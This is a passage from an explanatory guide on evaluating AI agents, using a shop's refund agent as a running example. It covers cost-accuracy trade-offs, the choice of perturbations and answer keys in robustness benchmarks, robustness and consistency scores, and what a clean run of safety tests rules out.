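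The vendor should also report what it spent on tuning. This is a one-time expense, so it matters less the more requests the agent handles. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, a search for shorter prompts cut the running cost of a question-answering system by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

A graph with one point for each system is the clearest way to present accuracy and cost together. A system is worth considering if no other is both cheaper and more accurate. In the table, the vote of three proposals fails this test because the refund agent costs less and completes more requests. The vote is still worth considering on time, because it takes 25 seconds and the refund agent takes 60, so the shop needs one graph for money and another for time. The shop can also mix systems. Sending half of the requests to the minimal agent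 and half to the refund agent would complete about 86.5% at an average of 7p each, so a product that charged 7p and completed 80% would be a poor choice.

Over 200 requests, the refund agent costs £12 more than the minimal agent and completes six more, which is £2 per extra completion. If a clerk paid £15 an hour would otherwise spend ten minutes on each of those six, the clerk's time would cost £2.50 per request. The refund agent is then slightly cheaper, provided the six-request lead is real and customers don't mind waiting another 40 seconds.

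## Choosing the perturbations

The refund agent completed an average of 79% of requests under five kinds of perturbation, against 72% for its baseline. Both averages depend on which five kinds the vendor chose. If the vendor replaced misspelt requests with payment failures, both averages could change by many points even if neither system changed.

An evaluator can choose perturbations in six steps:

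1. List the ways conditions vary in the deployment.
2. Find evidence that each variation occurs.
3. Build a test that reproduces it.
4. Work out the right answer to the altered task, which is usually the same as before.
5. Decide how often and how severely to apply the alteration.
6. Keep some kinds hidden from the developers.

For the shop, the first four steps might produce this list (the figures are invented):

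| Variation | Evidence in the shop's records | Test | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves out the order number | 45 of 100 sampled messages | Delete it, and let the simulated customer give it if asked | Ask for it, then issue the same refund |
| Short or misspelt message | 30 of 100 sampled messages | Use real customers' wording with the details changed | The same refund |
| Adverts among the search results | 30% of order lookups | Copy real adverts into the results | The same refund |
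| Order lookup fails | 1 lookup in 50 | Return the real error message | Try again |
| Payment system doesn't reply | 3 payments in 1,000 | Send no reply, after paying in half of the tests | Check whether the payment went through |

In the last row, the payment system doesn't reply but may still have paid the customer, so an agent that simply tries again could pay twice. All five rows describe accidents, so deliberate deception by customers needs separate tests.

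### A large example

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *AgentRobustBench*, using 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. In each task, the model has to call the right tool with the right details. For example, one task asks for the capital of Brazil and offers tools that look up a country's capital, largest city and population. The researchers applied 22 kinds of perturbation wherever they fitted, which produced 3,522 altered tests. For each kind, they looked for a published study or a fault that developers had reported on GitHub. They then reread every report and replaced two that described something else.

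The four groups of perturbations take their names from a standard mathematical model of decision-making, in which an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves the world into a new state. The table gives the average loss across 21 models, in percentage points, from an average clean accuracy of 66%:

| Group | What changes | Kinds | Tests | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
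| Observation | The wording of the request or of the tool descriptions | 4 | 796 | 3 |
| Action | The tool list gains a duplicate or a similar tool | 6 | 836 | 15 |
| Reward | Names and descriptions mislead about a tool's price or speed | 6 | 696 | 41 |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error | 6 | 1,194 | 29 |

Most of the "reward" tests add a phrase such as "please use a cost-effective option" to the request and a second version of the right tool to the tool list. The second version might have a name ending in "Budget" and a description that gives a higher price. Models often chose by name and ignored the description.

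Twenty of the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The other was o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. Within this range, size didn't reliably help. One family of models lost 43 points in the reward group at 8 billion parameters and 51 at 32 billion. These results don't show how much the much larger models of late 2026 would lose, so the 41-point loss is a poor forecast for a refund agent built on one of them.

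### From a fault report to a test

A fault report shows that a fault has happened at least once, but not how often, and a test based on the report may not reproduce the fault. The evidence for the timeout test is a report that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, set no time limit by default, so agents waited forever. In the test, the agent receives a clear message that the time limit has passed, which the agents in the report never got.

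Five of the six kinds of "action" perturbation are based on a single report, in which two tools with the same name froze the software. In the test, the model has to choose between the two tools, but the software doesn't freeze. These tests still measure useful abilities, but a shop worried about freezes needs a test in which the software freezes.

The typo test has a similar problem. The original report describes a misspelt name that an agent copied into a tool call. But the language model that wrote the typos had instructions to leave names, numbers, dates and technical terms alone. This excludes the typos most likely to do damage, such as a wrong digit in an order number, and may help explain why altered text lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. Those drops are also averages over four kinds of alteration, two of which reworded the tools' documentation and had almost no effect.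 Typos alone lowered o4-mini's score by 9 points and another model's by 13.

### Checking the right answer

Zhou and colleagues' test about Brazil shows how an altered answer key can change a result. In two of the six kinds of "reward" perturbation, they added a tool with an abbreviated name, such as "cou_info.cap", and made it the only correct choice. The original tool, "country_info.capital", was still listed, but a model that called it scored zero. The request didn't mention price or speed, so the model had little reason to avoid the obvious tool.

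All 21 models scored between 4% and 22% on these two kinds of perturbation. Without them, the group's average loss falls from 41 points to about 31, and o4-mini's falls from 33 to 13. The two kinds also have some of the weakest evidence, since Zhou and colleagues found no fault report that matches either exactly.

Part of the loss may also come from comparing different sets of tasks. The clean accuracy covers all 199 tasks, but the alterations didn't fit every task. Applying six kinds of alteration to all 199 would have produced 1,194 tests, and the reward group has only 696. A fairer comparison would use the clean results for only the tasks that were altered.

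The tool errors raise a similar question about the answer key. After an error on its first call, a model earned credit only by calling the right tool again. These are o4-mini's results:

| Error message on the first call | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Reply in an unreadable format | 67% |
| Timeout | 62% |
| Server error | 61% |
| Reply with missing or extra fields | 52% |
| Credentials rejected | 10% |
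| Too many requests | 7% |

If a system has rejected an agent's credentials, sending the same request again is usually pointless, and many businesses would want the agent to report the problem. In this test, reporting it scored zero. The test also gave no credit for waiting after too many requests, which is the sensible response. Without these two errors, o4-mini's average loss falls from 28 points to 10. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) instead treats denied permission as something an agent normally shouldn't retry.

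Rewordings can also change the right answer, especially when a language model writes them. Zhou and colleagues had another model rate 196 pairs of original and altered text on a five-point scale. The averages were between 4.7 and 5.0, and no pair scored below 3. But in one pair that scored 3, the altered text misspelt the names of a patient and a doctor, despite the instruction to leave names alone. In another, the description of a tool's input changed from "standard deviation" to "variance measure". Variance is the square of standard deviation, so a model that followed the new description could send 4 where the tool expected 2.

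A model that judges meaning can miss such changes. In *perturber*, a catalogue of text alterations with software to apply them, Tran (2026) used a language model to judge whether 313 pairs of original and altered texts had the same meaning. For changes to individual words, such as typos and synonyms, the judge found the same meaning 74% of the time. The check exposed two faults in the software, which Tran corrected. But in one published example, the judge found the same meaning in a question about what the capital of France is and an altered version that begins "Why did the capital of France".

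People can check whether an altered task still has an answer. Zheng and colleagues did this for their hardest kind of perturbation, which removes information from a tool's reply. The seven models they tested averaged 14% on it. An annotator judged whether the original answer could still be worked out from each of 60 altered replies. At least part of the answer was recoverable in all 20 lightly altered replies, 14 of the 20 medium ones and 7 of the 20 heavy ones. A failure at the heavy level is therefore weak evidence about a model, since most of those replies no longer contained the answer. The models also saw the customer's request, which may have helped them a little.

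A task with missing information can still be a fair test if the agent has a way to get that information. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removed facts from some tasks and had a simulated user supply them if the agent asked. The answer key then required the agent to ask. Similarly, an outdated refund policy is a fair test only if the agent can find the current one.

The shop could check its altered requests cheaply by giving two clerks 50 of them, without the originals, and asking what should happen in each case. If both clerks give the answer in the key, the evaluators can keep the request. If they agree on a different answer, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree, the evaluators should repair the request or drop it.

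The clerks can also say whether the messages sound like customers. A model usually rewords a polite, complete request as another polite, complete request, whereas real people are often brief and less polite, as the comparison with simulated customers showed. Zhou and colleagues had trouble even producing typos, because stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse to add them, so they used the older GPT-4o-mini. The shop can vary the wording without a model by finding ten real messages that ask for the same thing and changing the names and order numbers.

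### Frequency and severity

Zhou and colleagues applied each error in every test of its kind, which is sensible for measuring the error's effect. If the shop's payment system failed in 2% of requests and the evaluators copied that rate, only about four of 200 tests would include a failure, too few to learn much from.

How often each problem occurs matters when the shop combines the results. Suppose again that the 79% average comes from four mild kinds at 85% and payment failures at 55%. If 40% of the shop's requests have a mild alteration, 2% have a payment failure and 58% have neither, the agent should complete 0.58 × 88 + 0.40 × 85 + 0.02 × 55, or about 86%. If 20% had a payment failure and 40% had neither problem, the result would be about 80%. The vendor's equal weighting would suit a shop in which every request has a problem and one in five has a payment failure.

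Severity includes how long a fault lasts. In the main tests by Zhou and colleagues, every error disappeared when the model tried again. When they ran one small model with a timeout that could recur up to three times, its success rate fell from 48% to 15%.

Some faults also come without an error message. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, which places faults at chosen points along a task that usually takes five to 15 tool calls. Some faults produce an error message. Others produce a reply that looks normal but is wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either type can be temporary or permanent. After a temporary fault, the agent should try again. After a permanent one, it should use another tool that does the same job, or stop if there is none. Averaged over nine models, the agents recovered at these rates:

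| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong but normal-looking reply | 28% | 18% |

Zhou and colleagues tested only temporary faults with error messages, the easiest of the four combinations here. Xu and colleagues read 30 failed runs of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks it had completed in their unaltered form. In 27 of the runs, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, which shows why wrong information is so difficult.

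The agents in ToolMaze had a prompt that warned them about tool failures and suggested what to do, and they did worse without it. On tasks with temporary wrong replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 28% with the warning and 6% without it. A vendor should therefore test the refund agent with the exact prompt it will have when customers use it.

The size of an alteration is a poor guide to its severity. In one part of their study, Xu and colleagues rewrote a tool's description so that it was false, and the model Hunyuan-3-High lost a net four successes in 19 tests. When they added a tool that didn't exist, the model lost a net one in 23. These numbers are small, but Xu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A call to a missing tool fails visibly, while a tool with a false description still works, so the model gets no sign that it has misunderstood. Evaluators should base severity on the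 deployment's records, such as how long outages usually last.

### Alterations that occur together

On a busy day, the shop may get hurried messages while its order system is also failing. Zheng and colleagues tested such combinations with a set of simulated tools. They altered tool names and descriptions, the user's request, the tool's reply, or the error messages, at three levels of severity. Seven models completed 98% of the unaltered tasks. Altered tool names and descriptions reduced this to 92%, and altered replies to 46%. The researchers then combined pairs of alterations:

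| | Medium severity | Heavy severity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two alterations alone | 75% | 51% |
| The more damaging alteration alone | 62% | 29% |
| Both together | 45% | 20% |

The two alterations together reduced success more than the worse of the two did alone. If they cause failures independently, the combined success rate should be the product of their separate rates. At medium severity, this predicts about 0.62 × 0.89, or 55%, ten points above the actual result. At heavy severity it predicts 21%, which is almost exactly right. Both predictions are rough because they multiply averages over five pairs and seven models.

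Results varied between pairs. The largest extra losses came from combining a reply that contained several candidate answers with either similar-looking tools or a self-contradictory request. Two other pairs were 8 and 11 points easier than the more damaging alteration alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a clear error message can make a confusing task easier to judge. Chance may also have contributed, because each model attempted only 16 tests per pair at each severity. Since the results are so irregular, the shop should run the combinations that appear in its records rather than estimate their effects from the results for single alterations.

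### The weak point depends on the work

Xu and colleagues altered four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedures, the history of earlier work, and the descriptions of the tools. They removed information from each source, added irrelevant information, or made the information wrong, which gave 12 kinds of perturbation. They applied every kind to 25 professional tasks in fields such as banking and law from the APEX-Agents benchmark, and to 25 long office tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. Ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted the tasks in the same harness.

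On average, the models lost 22% of their clean score on the professional tasks and 26% on the office tasks. These are relative losses, whereas Zhou and colleagues report percentage points. For the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, altered procedures lowered scores most on the professional tasks, and missing information in the user's request lowered them most on the office tasks. A set of perturbations that finds a legal assistant's main weakness may therefore miss a refund agent's.

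The researchers also compared which tasks each kind of alteration damaged. Two different alterations to the same source, such as missing and wrong procedures, tended to damage more similar tasks than the same alteration to two different sources. If the shop can run only four kinds of test, it should therefore alter the customer's message, the refund policy, the conversation history and the tool descriptions in one way each, rather than the message in four ways. The pattern was moderate, and every kind of alteration still damaged some tasks that the others didn't.

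These comparisons have wide margins of error. Each model attempted each version of a task once, and a clean score of 32% on the office tasks means only eight successes. The difference between the two kinds of work is more convincing than the models' ranking.

### Two tests with the same name

Two vendors that both report results for "typos" may have tested different changes. Zhou and colleagues asked a language model to add two to four typos to each request, leaving names and numbers unchanged. Tran's catalogue includes separate entries for random letter errors, imitated keyboard slips, text that a language model rewrites in the style of a careless typist, and dropped apostrophes. An agent could handle dropped apostrophes well and random letter errors badly.

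Tran argues that robustness figures from different studies aren't comparable because researchers write their own, slightly different versions of the alterations for each study. These differences could be enough to change which system looks better. Tran cites a study in which a single alteration reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases.

The catalogue has 68 alterations, each with a fixed name and definition. An evaluator gives the software a text, the name of an alteration, its settings and a seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices. The same inputs always produce the same altered text, except for 16 alterations that call a language model. Two vendors who used it could report results for the same requests with the same kind of typos. They could still choose different alterations, because Tran deliberately left the choice to the evaluator. The catalogue alters only text,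 so it can't simulate a failing payment system.

Whatever software they use, evaluators should publish the altered tests as well as the scores. In Tran's experiments with multiple-choice questions, swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" hardly changed the models' average scores. But about 50 answers changed for each model, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

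### How the choice of set biases the result

Evaluators tend to include perturbations that are easy to generate. Zhou and colleagues produced most of theirs with rules or a short prompt to a language model, and the language model cost less than $10 in total. They list eight other faults that developers have reported but their benchmark leaves out, including tools that return false or outdated data, tools that report success without doing anything, and conversations so long that the model loses track of important details. Four of the eight would need software that runs the tools. ToolMaze and the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues suggest that bad data in a tool's reply does more damage than most of the faults that Zhou and colleagues included.

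Faults that are easy to vary also get more weight. Duplicate tool names account for five of the 22 kinds, so in an average over all tests they count for more than typos and reworded requests together. Evaluators can avoid this by averaging within each fault before averaging across faults.

Practical limits can also affect which tests are included. Xu and colleagues used only 25 of Toolathlon's 79 office tasks, because the others hadn't finished every run within the computing budget. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the results cover only the shorter ones. Zheng and colleagues left out combinations on which nearly every model failed, because such tests can't rank the models, but those combinations would matter most to a shop that expects them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the alterations for Xu and colleagues and was also one of the ten models they tested. It lost only 4% on the professional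 tasks but 25% on the office tasks, so there is no clear sign that choosing the alterations helped it.

A vendor can also choose the perturbations that its rivals handle badly. Suppose the refund agent and its baseline are equally good, each completing 75% of altered requests. The vendor tries ten kinds of alteration on 200 requests each. Chance alone would typically put a gap of around 4 points between the two systems on each kind. If the vendor reports only the five kinds on which its agent compared best with the baseline, the agent will appear to lead by about 3 points. Real differences between the kinds would increase this lead, because the vendor could leave out those its agent handles badly. A buyer should ask when the vendor chose the five kinds and how many others it tried.

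### Keeping some kinds hidden

Developers can train an agent on the same perturbations that evaluators use to test it. To measure how this affects scores, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 3,900 altered examples from the observation, action and reward groups. They compared it with a model of the same size trained by the same method on unaltered examples. None of the training examples contained a tool error.

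The new model lost 23 points under tool errors instead of 32, so training on three groups removed about 27% of the loss in the fourth. Clean accuracy was about the same. The new model gave up less often after an error, and the researchers suggest that training on difficult examples made it more persistent.

Some of this improvement may not be useful. Success after rejected credentials rose from 11% to 22%, but the answer key gave credit for trying again. A refund agent that has learned to repeat failed calls might also repeat a payment that had already gone through. The result shows that training on some perturbations can change behaviour on others, but whether the change is good depends on how the agent should respond in deployment.

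The researchers ran a second experiment to test how much of the benefit carries over to a new group. They measured accuracy on the reward group after three kinds of training:

| Training examples | Accuracy on misleading tool information |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18.8% |
| Observation and action groups | 23.0% |
| Observation, action and reward groups | 30.3% |

The last two training sets were the same size. Training on the other groups added about 4 points, and including the group being tested added another 7. So roughly a third of the gain carried over to a group the model wasn't trained on. This was one small model, and the share may differ in others. But if the refund agent's developers trained it on the vendor's five kinds, the 79% probably overstates how well it would handle a sixth kind.

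Hiding individual test requests wouldn't have revealed this, because none of the test tasks appeared in the training data and practice on the same kind of alteration still raised the score. The evaluators need to hide whole kinds of alteration. The shop could tell the vendor about three rows of its list and keep two to itself, perhaps the adverts and the payment system that doesn't reply. It would then compare the agent's losses on the known and hidden kinds. A much larger loss on the hidden kinds could mean that the developers had prepared for the test, although the hidden kinds might just be harder. Running the baseline on both would help show which explanation is right.

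A hidden kind of perturbation stays hidden only until the developers see the results. If the shop reports that the agent paid 12 customers twice, the vendor will rightly fix that fault, and the next release will need a new hidden test, which the shop can draw from its fault log.

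## Calculating robustness and consistency scores

The usual robustness score divides an agent's accuracy on altered tests by its clean accuracy and caps the result at 1:

robustness = min(perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

The refund agent completed 88% of unaltered requests and 79% of altered ones, so its robustness score is 79/88, or 0.90. The baseline scores 72/76, or 0.95. The baseline looks more robust, although it completed fewer requests in both conditions. At these rates, the refund agent would complete 158 of 200 altered requests and the baseline 144.

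Evaluators divide the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy because a plain difference makes weak agents look too robust, since they have few successes to lose. Xu and colleagues give this reason for using relative losses. In their tests, GPT-5.6-Sol lost a similar number of points on professional tasks (4.9) and office tasks (4.3). But its clean score was 85.5% on the professional tasks and 34.0% on the office tasks, so it lost 6% of its successes on the former and 13% on the latter.

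The ratio can also make weak agents look robust. An agent that does nothing would pass 20% of the vendor's requests however customers worded them, so it would earn a perfect 1. The ratio is most useful for comparing agents with similar clean accuracy. For example, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both completed 64% of the unaltered professional tasks, but under perturbation the first lost about 15% of its score and the second 43%.

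The cap also hides improvements under perturbation. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues found that one of the larger models scored about a point higher when the tool list gained a duplicate or similar tool. That could be chance, or the extra tool may have helped the model tell the options apart. With the cap, an agent that scores 1.1 on one kind of perturbation and 0.9 on another averages 0.95 instead of 1. Evaluators can avoid this by averaging the accuracies before dividing.

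### Figures to report beside the ratio

The vendor should publish both accuracies, the result for each kind of perturbation, and a margin of error. If it altered every request in all five ways, it ran 1,000 altered tests on each system. If all the tests are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the two ratios is about ±0.10, so the baseline's lead of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

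That margin is rough because five versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together, and both systems faced the same requests. Resampling the requests gives a better margin. Software draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, then recalculates both ratios and the difference between them using every version of the requests it drew. It repeats this thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the margin.

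The number of tokens an agent uses to succeed under perturbation also matters. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when the tasks were altered, and that successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median successful run used almost the same number of tokens as before, so a small number of very long runs caused the increase. A refund agent could likewise reach 79% by keeping a few customers waiting for ten minutes while it repeated failed searches.

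### What an average assumes

As the earlier example with payment failures showed, an equally weighted average such as the vendor's 79% is a poor forecast for a shop with a different mix of conditions. Suppose the agent completes 86% of requests under each of four wording changes and 51% under tool faults, which also averages 79%. Two shops could then expect quite different results:

| | Unaltered | Reworded | Tool fault | Expected completion |
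|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 70% | 28% | 2% | 86.7% |
| Shop B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80.2% |

For shop A, the calculation is 0.70 × 88 + 0.28 × 86 + 0.02 × 51.

The shares in the formula must be shares of requests, but fault logs usually count calls. If each tool call independently fails 2% of the time and a request takes ten calls, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of requests include at least one failure. A shop that put the 2% from its log into the formula would expect shop A's result and get something closer to shop B's. Real faults also cluster, as when many calls fail together during an outage, so fewer requests have a fault than this calculation gives, but each is harder to rescue.

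Which system is better can also depend on the mix. Suppose the baseline completes 72% of requests under each of the five kinds of perturbation. The refund agent then leads by 12 points on unaltered requests but trails by 21 points under tool faults. If all the other requests are unaltered, the baseline completes more requests overall once tool faults affect more than about 36% of them (12 / (12 + 21)). Comparing 79% with 72% does not show this reversal.

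### Intensity scales

Some evaluators also vary the strength of the perturbations. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses two scales on 20 invented tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. The first, ε, measures changes to the request. A value of 0.1 means synonyms, new date formats and a different order, and 0.2 adds irrelevant details, corrections halfway through and full rewording. The second, λ, measures tool faults and roughly matches the chance that a tool call fails.

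The ε and λ values are closer to labels than to measurements. Gupta defines ε as the sum of the weights of the alterations applied but doesn't give the weights, so there is no reason to think that 0.2 is twice as hard as 0.1. The formal definition also places full rewording at 0.3, while the experiments place it at 0.2. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the fault rate from 7.5% to 17.5% and also adds new types of fault. The lower level has timeouts, slow replies and empty replies, and the higher one adds rate limits, incomplete replies, changed data formats and outdated data. If an agent does worse at the higher level, either the higher fault rate or the new types of fault could be responsible.

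Gupta then combines the results into a "surface volume", which gives every level equal weight. The experiments used three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, so only one of the six combinations represents ordinary conditions, but 70% of requests in shop A arrive under those conditions.

The experiments used two older models. As ε rose from 0 to 0.2, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta concludes that a simple agent resists perturbation better than one that writes reflections on its failures. At ε = 0.2, though, the two agents completed 72 and 69 of 80 runs, a gap too small to settle the question. Gupta's advice to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark is too general, because the same refund agent would lose about one point in shop A and eight in shop B.

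### Two studies with opposite results

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues used the capped ratio to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve finding facts on the web, reading files and running code, and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. They ran every task five times unaltered and had GPT-4o reword each one five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further tests they injected faults into 20% of tool calls, or changed data formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

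Most models scored close to 1 under tool faults and format changes, and their scores differed more when requests were reworded. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy from rewording, but on GAIA several lost a lot.

AgentRobustBench produced the opposite pattern. Converted to ratios, the averages that Zhou and colleagues report are 0.96 for altered wording and 0.56 for tool errors. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

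| | Rabanser and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 commercial models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 models, 20 of them small |
| Tasks | Many steps | One tool call |
| Errors the agent sees | About 2% of calls | The first call in every test |
| Credit after an error | If the final result is right | If the next message repeats the right call |
| Altered wording | The whole request, typed carelessly | Requests or tool documentation, with names and numbers left alone |

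The difference in visible errors probably matters most for tool faults. In the Princeton pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives anything. The retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases. With a 20% fault rate, the agent would see an error in only about 2.1% of its calls (0.20 × 0.105), and the chance of at least one error in a task with ten tool calls is about 19%. An agent that gave up at every error could still score around 0.81, so a score near 1 is weaker evidence of good recovery than the 20% fault rate suggests.

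AgentRobustBench's answer key rewarded retries even after rejected credentials or too many requests, which probably lowered the results. Excluding those two error types raises o4-mini's ratio under tool errors from 0.61 to 0.86.

How much an agent's performance changes with wording may depend mostly on the length of the task. An agent that has to make one call from a short list of tools will usually choose the same tool however the customer phrases the request. In an open-ended web task, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to different searches, and later steps build on any mistake. Rabanser and colleagues offer this explanation for the gap between their two benchmarks.

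Some of their rewordings may also have changed the task. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and Paris, which removes two reasoning steps. Other rewordings could have dropped a detail that the agent needed. The protocol filters out very short rewordings but doesn't check that the meaning is unchanged.

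Neither study varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. A shop with a strong model and long conversations is closer to the Princeton set-up, but it should count how many errors its own software passes to the agent.

Two runs with the same fault can also give an agent different information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects faults such as a reservation tool that reports success without changing the booking. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again, either before or after it tells the customer that the flight has changed. In 44 of 1,191 runs on shop and airline tasks, the agent relied on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. In 17 of these, the agent had the evidence before it first used the false information. In the other 27, it acted before checking, and the evidence appeared only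 afterwards. A developer would fix these problems differently, so a fault score should come with both counts.

### How perturbations change a ranking

Tran's figure of 63% for changed rankings comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the questions in eight standard tests of language models. The figure covers the ranking of six open-weight models after a single kind of alteration and counts any change in order, including two nearly tied models swapping places.

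A rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, gives a better idea of the size of the change. When the researchers split words or put spaces around punctuation, and gave the models no worked examples, the correlation with the original ranking was between 0.87 and 0.91. With six models, that is about the result of two separate pairs of neighbours swapping places. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the question lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67, about the result of the best model dropping to fourth.

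The type of rewording also mattered. Typos, extra spaces and similar changes lowered the models' scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points, counting only the most damaging change of this type on each test. Paraphrases written by GPT-4o lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, except for GPT-5, which lost 5.7. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language. This may also help explain why the careless rewordings in the Princeton study noticeably hurt performance.

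These results come from models answering questions, mostly multiple-choice ones, rather than from agents. An agent can ask the customer what a garbled message means, but it can also carry a misreading through later steps. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of an alteration from the ordinary variation between runs. Some of the rankings might have changed without any alteration. Evaluators can check this by rerunning the unaltered tests and counting how often the rankings change.

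For agents, the kind of work can change a robustness ranking as much as the wording does. Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between ten models' robustness rankings on professional tasks and on office tasks. Kimi K3 lost the smallest share of its score on the professional tasks, 2.5%, but ranked sixth on the office tasks with a loss of 28%.

### Repeated runs

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and take the share of successful runs, p. The task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs per task, the scores are:

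| Successful runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the consistency score is only useful alongside accuracy. If the refund agent failed the same 24 requests in every run and completed the others, it would score 1. If it instead had an 88% chance of completing each request, it would score about 0.66 on average with five runs per request, but 0.58 with a very large number of runs. Because a task can look more predictable than it is when there are only a few runs, evaluators should compare consistency scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

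In the Princeton study, consistency was modest for all 15 models, and the newest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order. The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success. Over the 24 months of releases, it improved much more slowly than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers used the least random setting where a model allowed it, so products with other settings may vary more.

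Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, published results from repeated runs of more recent models. They built 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of messages, bookings and outdated web pages. Twelve models attempted each task three times in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort. These are GPT-6 Astra's results, averaged over harnesses and effort levels, beside the results if runs were independent and every task had the same chance of success:

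| | Measured | Same chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one success in three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Three successes in three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

The large differences mean that some tasks were much harder than others for this model. It succeeded all three times on 48.8% of tasks, failed all three times on 24.9% and had mixed results on the other 26.3%. If every task had been equally hard, about 70% would have had mixed results. The model's consistency score on the Princeton scale is about 0.77, compared with 0.38 if the tasks had been equally hard. Another attempt would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks it failed every time probably need a better model, a different tool or a person.

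Three attempts can't show that a task is safe to leave to the agent, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will pass all three 73% of the time.

The best rate to use depends on the work. The chance of at least one success in three attempts suits a programmer who can test three versions of the code and keep one that works, while the chance of three successes suits work that the agent will repeat unchecked. Different rates can favour different set-ups. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0% of single attempts in the Claude Code harness and 61.0% in the Pi harness, but succeeded three times out of three in 44.7% of cases in Claude Code and 48.3% in Pi. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but a larger one would matter to a shop that wants to treat identical customers the same way.

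The grader can make an agent look more or less consistent than it is. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 failed only because the answer didn't name all the files that supported it. An agent that always chooses correctly but always leaves out a file fails every time. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Mixed results on a task may come from the grader, and evaluators can check for this by grading the same answers twice.

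The refund agent's vendor ran each test once, so nobody can calculate the agent's consistency or tell whether it would fail the same 24 requests every time. Running all 200 requests three times would help settle this. The agent would succeed all three times on 88% of the requests if it always failed the same 24, and on about 68% if it had an 88% chance of succeeding on every request.

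## Working out what a passed test set shows

The vendor reports that the refund agent issued no forbidden refunds in 100 safety tests. A buyer will want to know how often it might issue one in the shop, and testing alone can't show that it never will. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs" but never their absence.

Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It could receive 2⁵⁴ pairs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test would cover a negligible share of the pairs and might miss whole classes of difficult ones. He concluded that engineers have to reason about a mechanism's internal structure. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model well enough to prove that it will follow a refund policy,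 so buyers depend on tests. A clean result does rule some things out, and a short calculation shows how much.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose the agent pays a forbidden request with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, so the largest value that remains is the solution of

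(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 100 tests the upper bound is 3.0%. An agent that paid 3% of forbidden requests would pass all 100 tests only about one time in 20. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But if the shop gets 2,000 forbidden requests a year, passing the vendor's tests doesn't rule out about 60 wrong payments a year.

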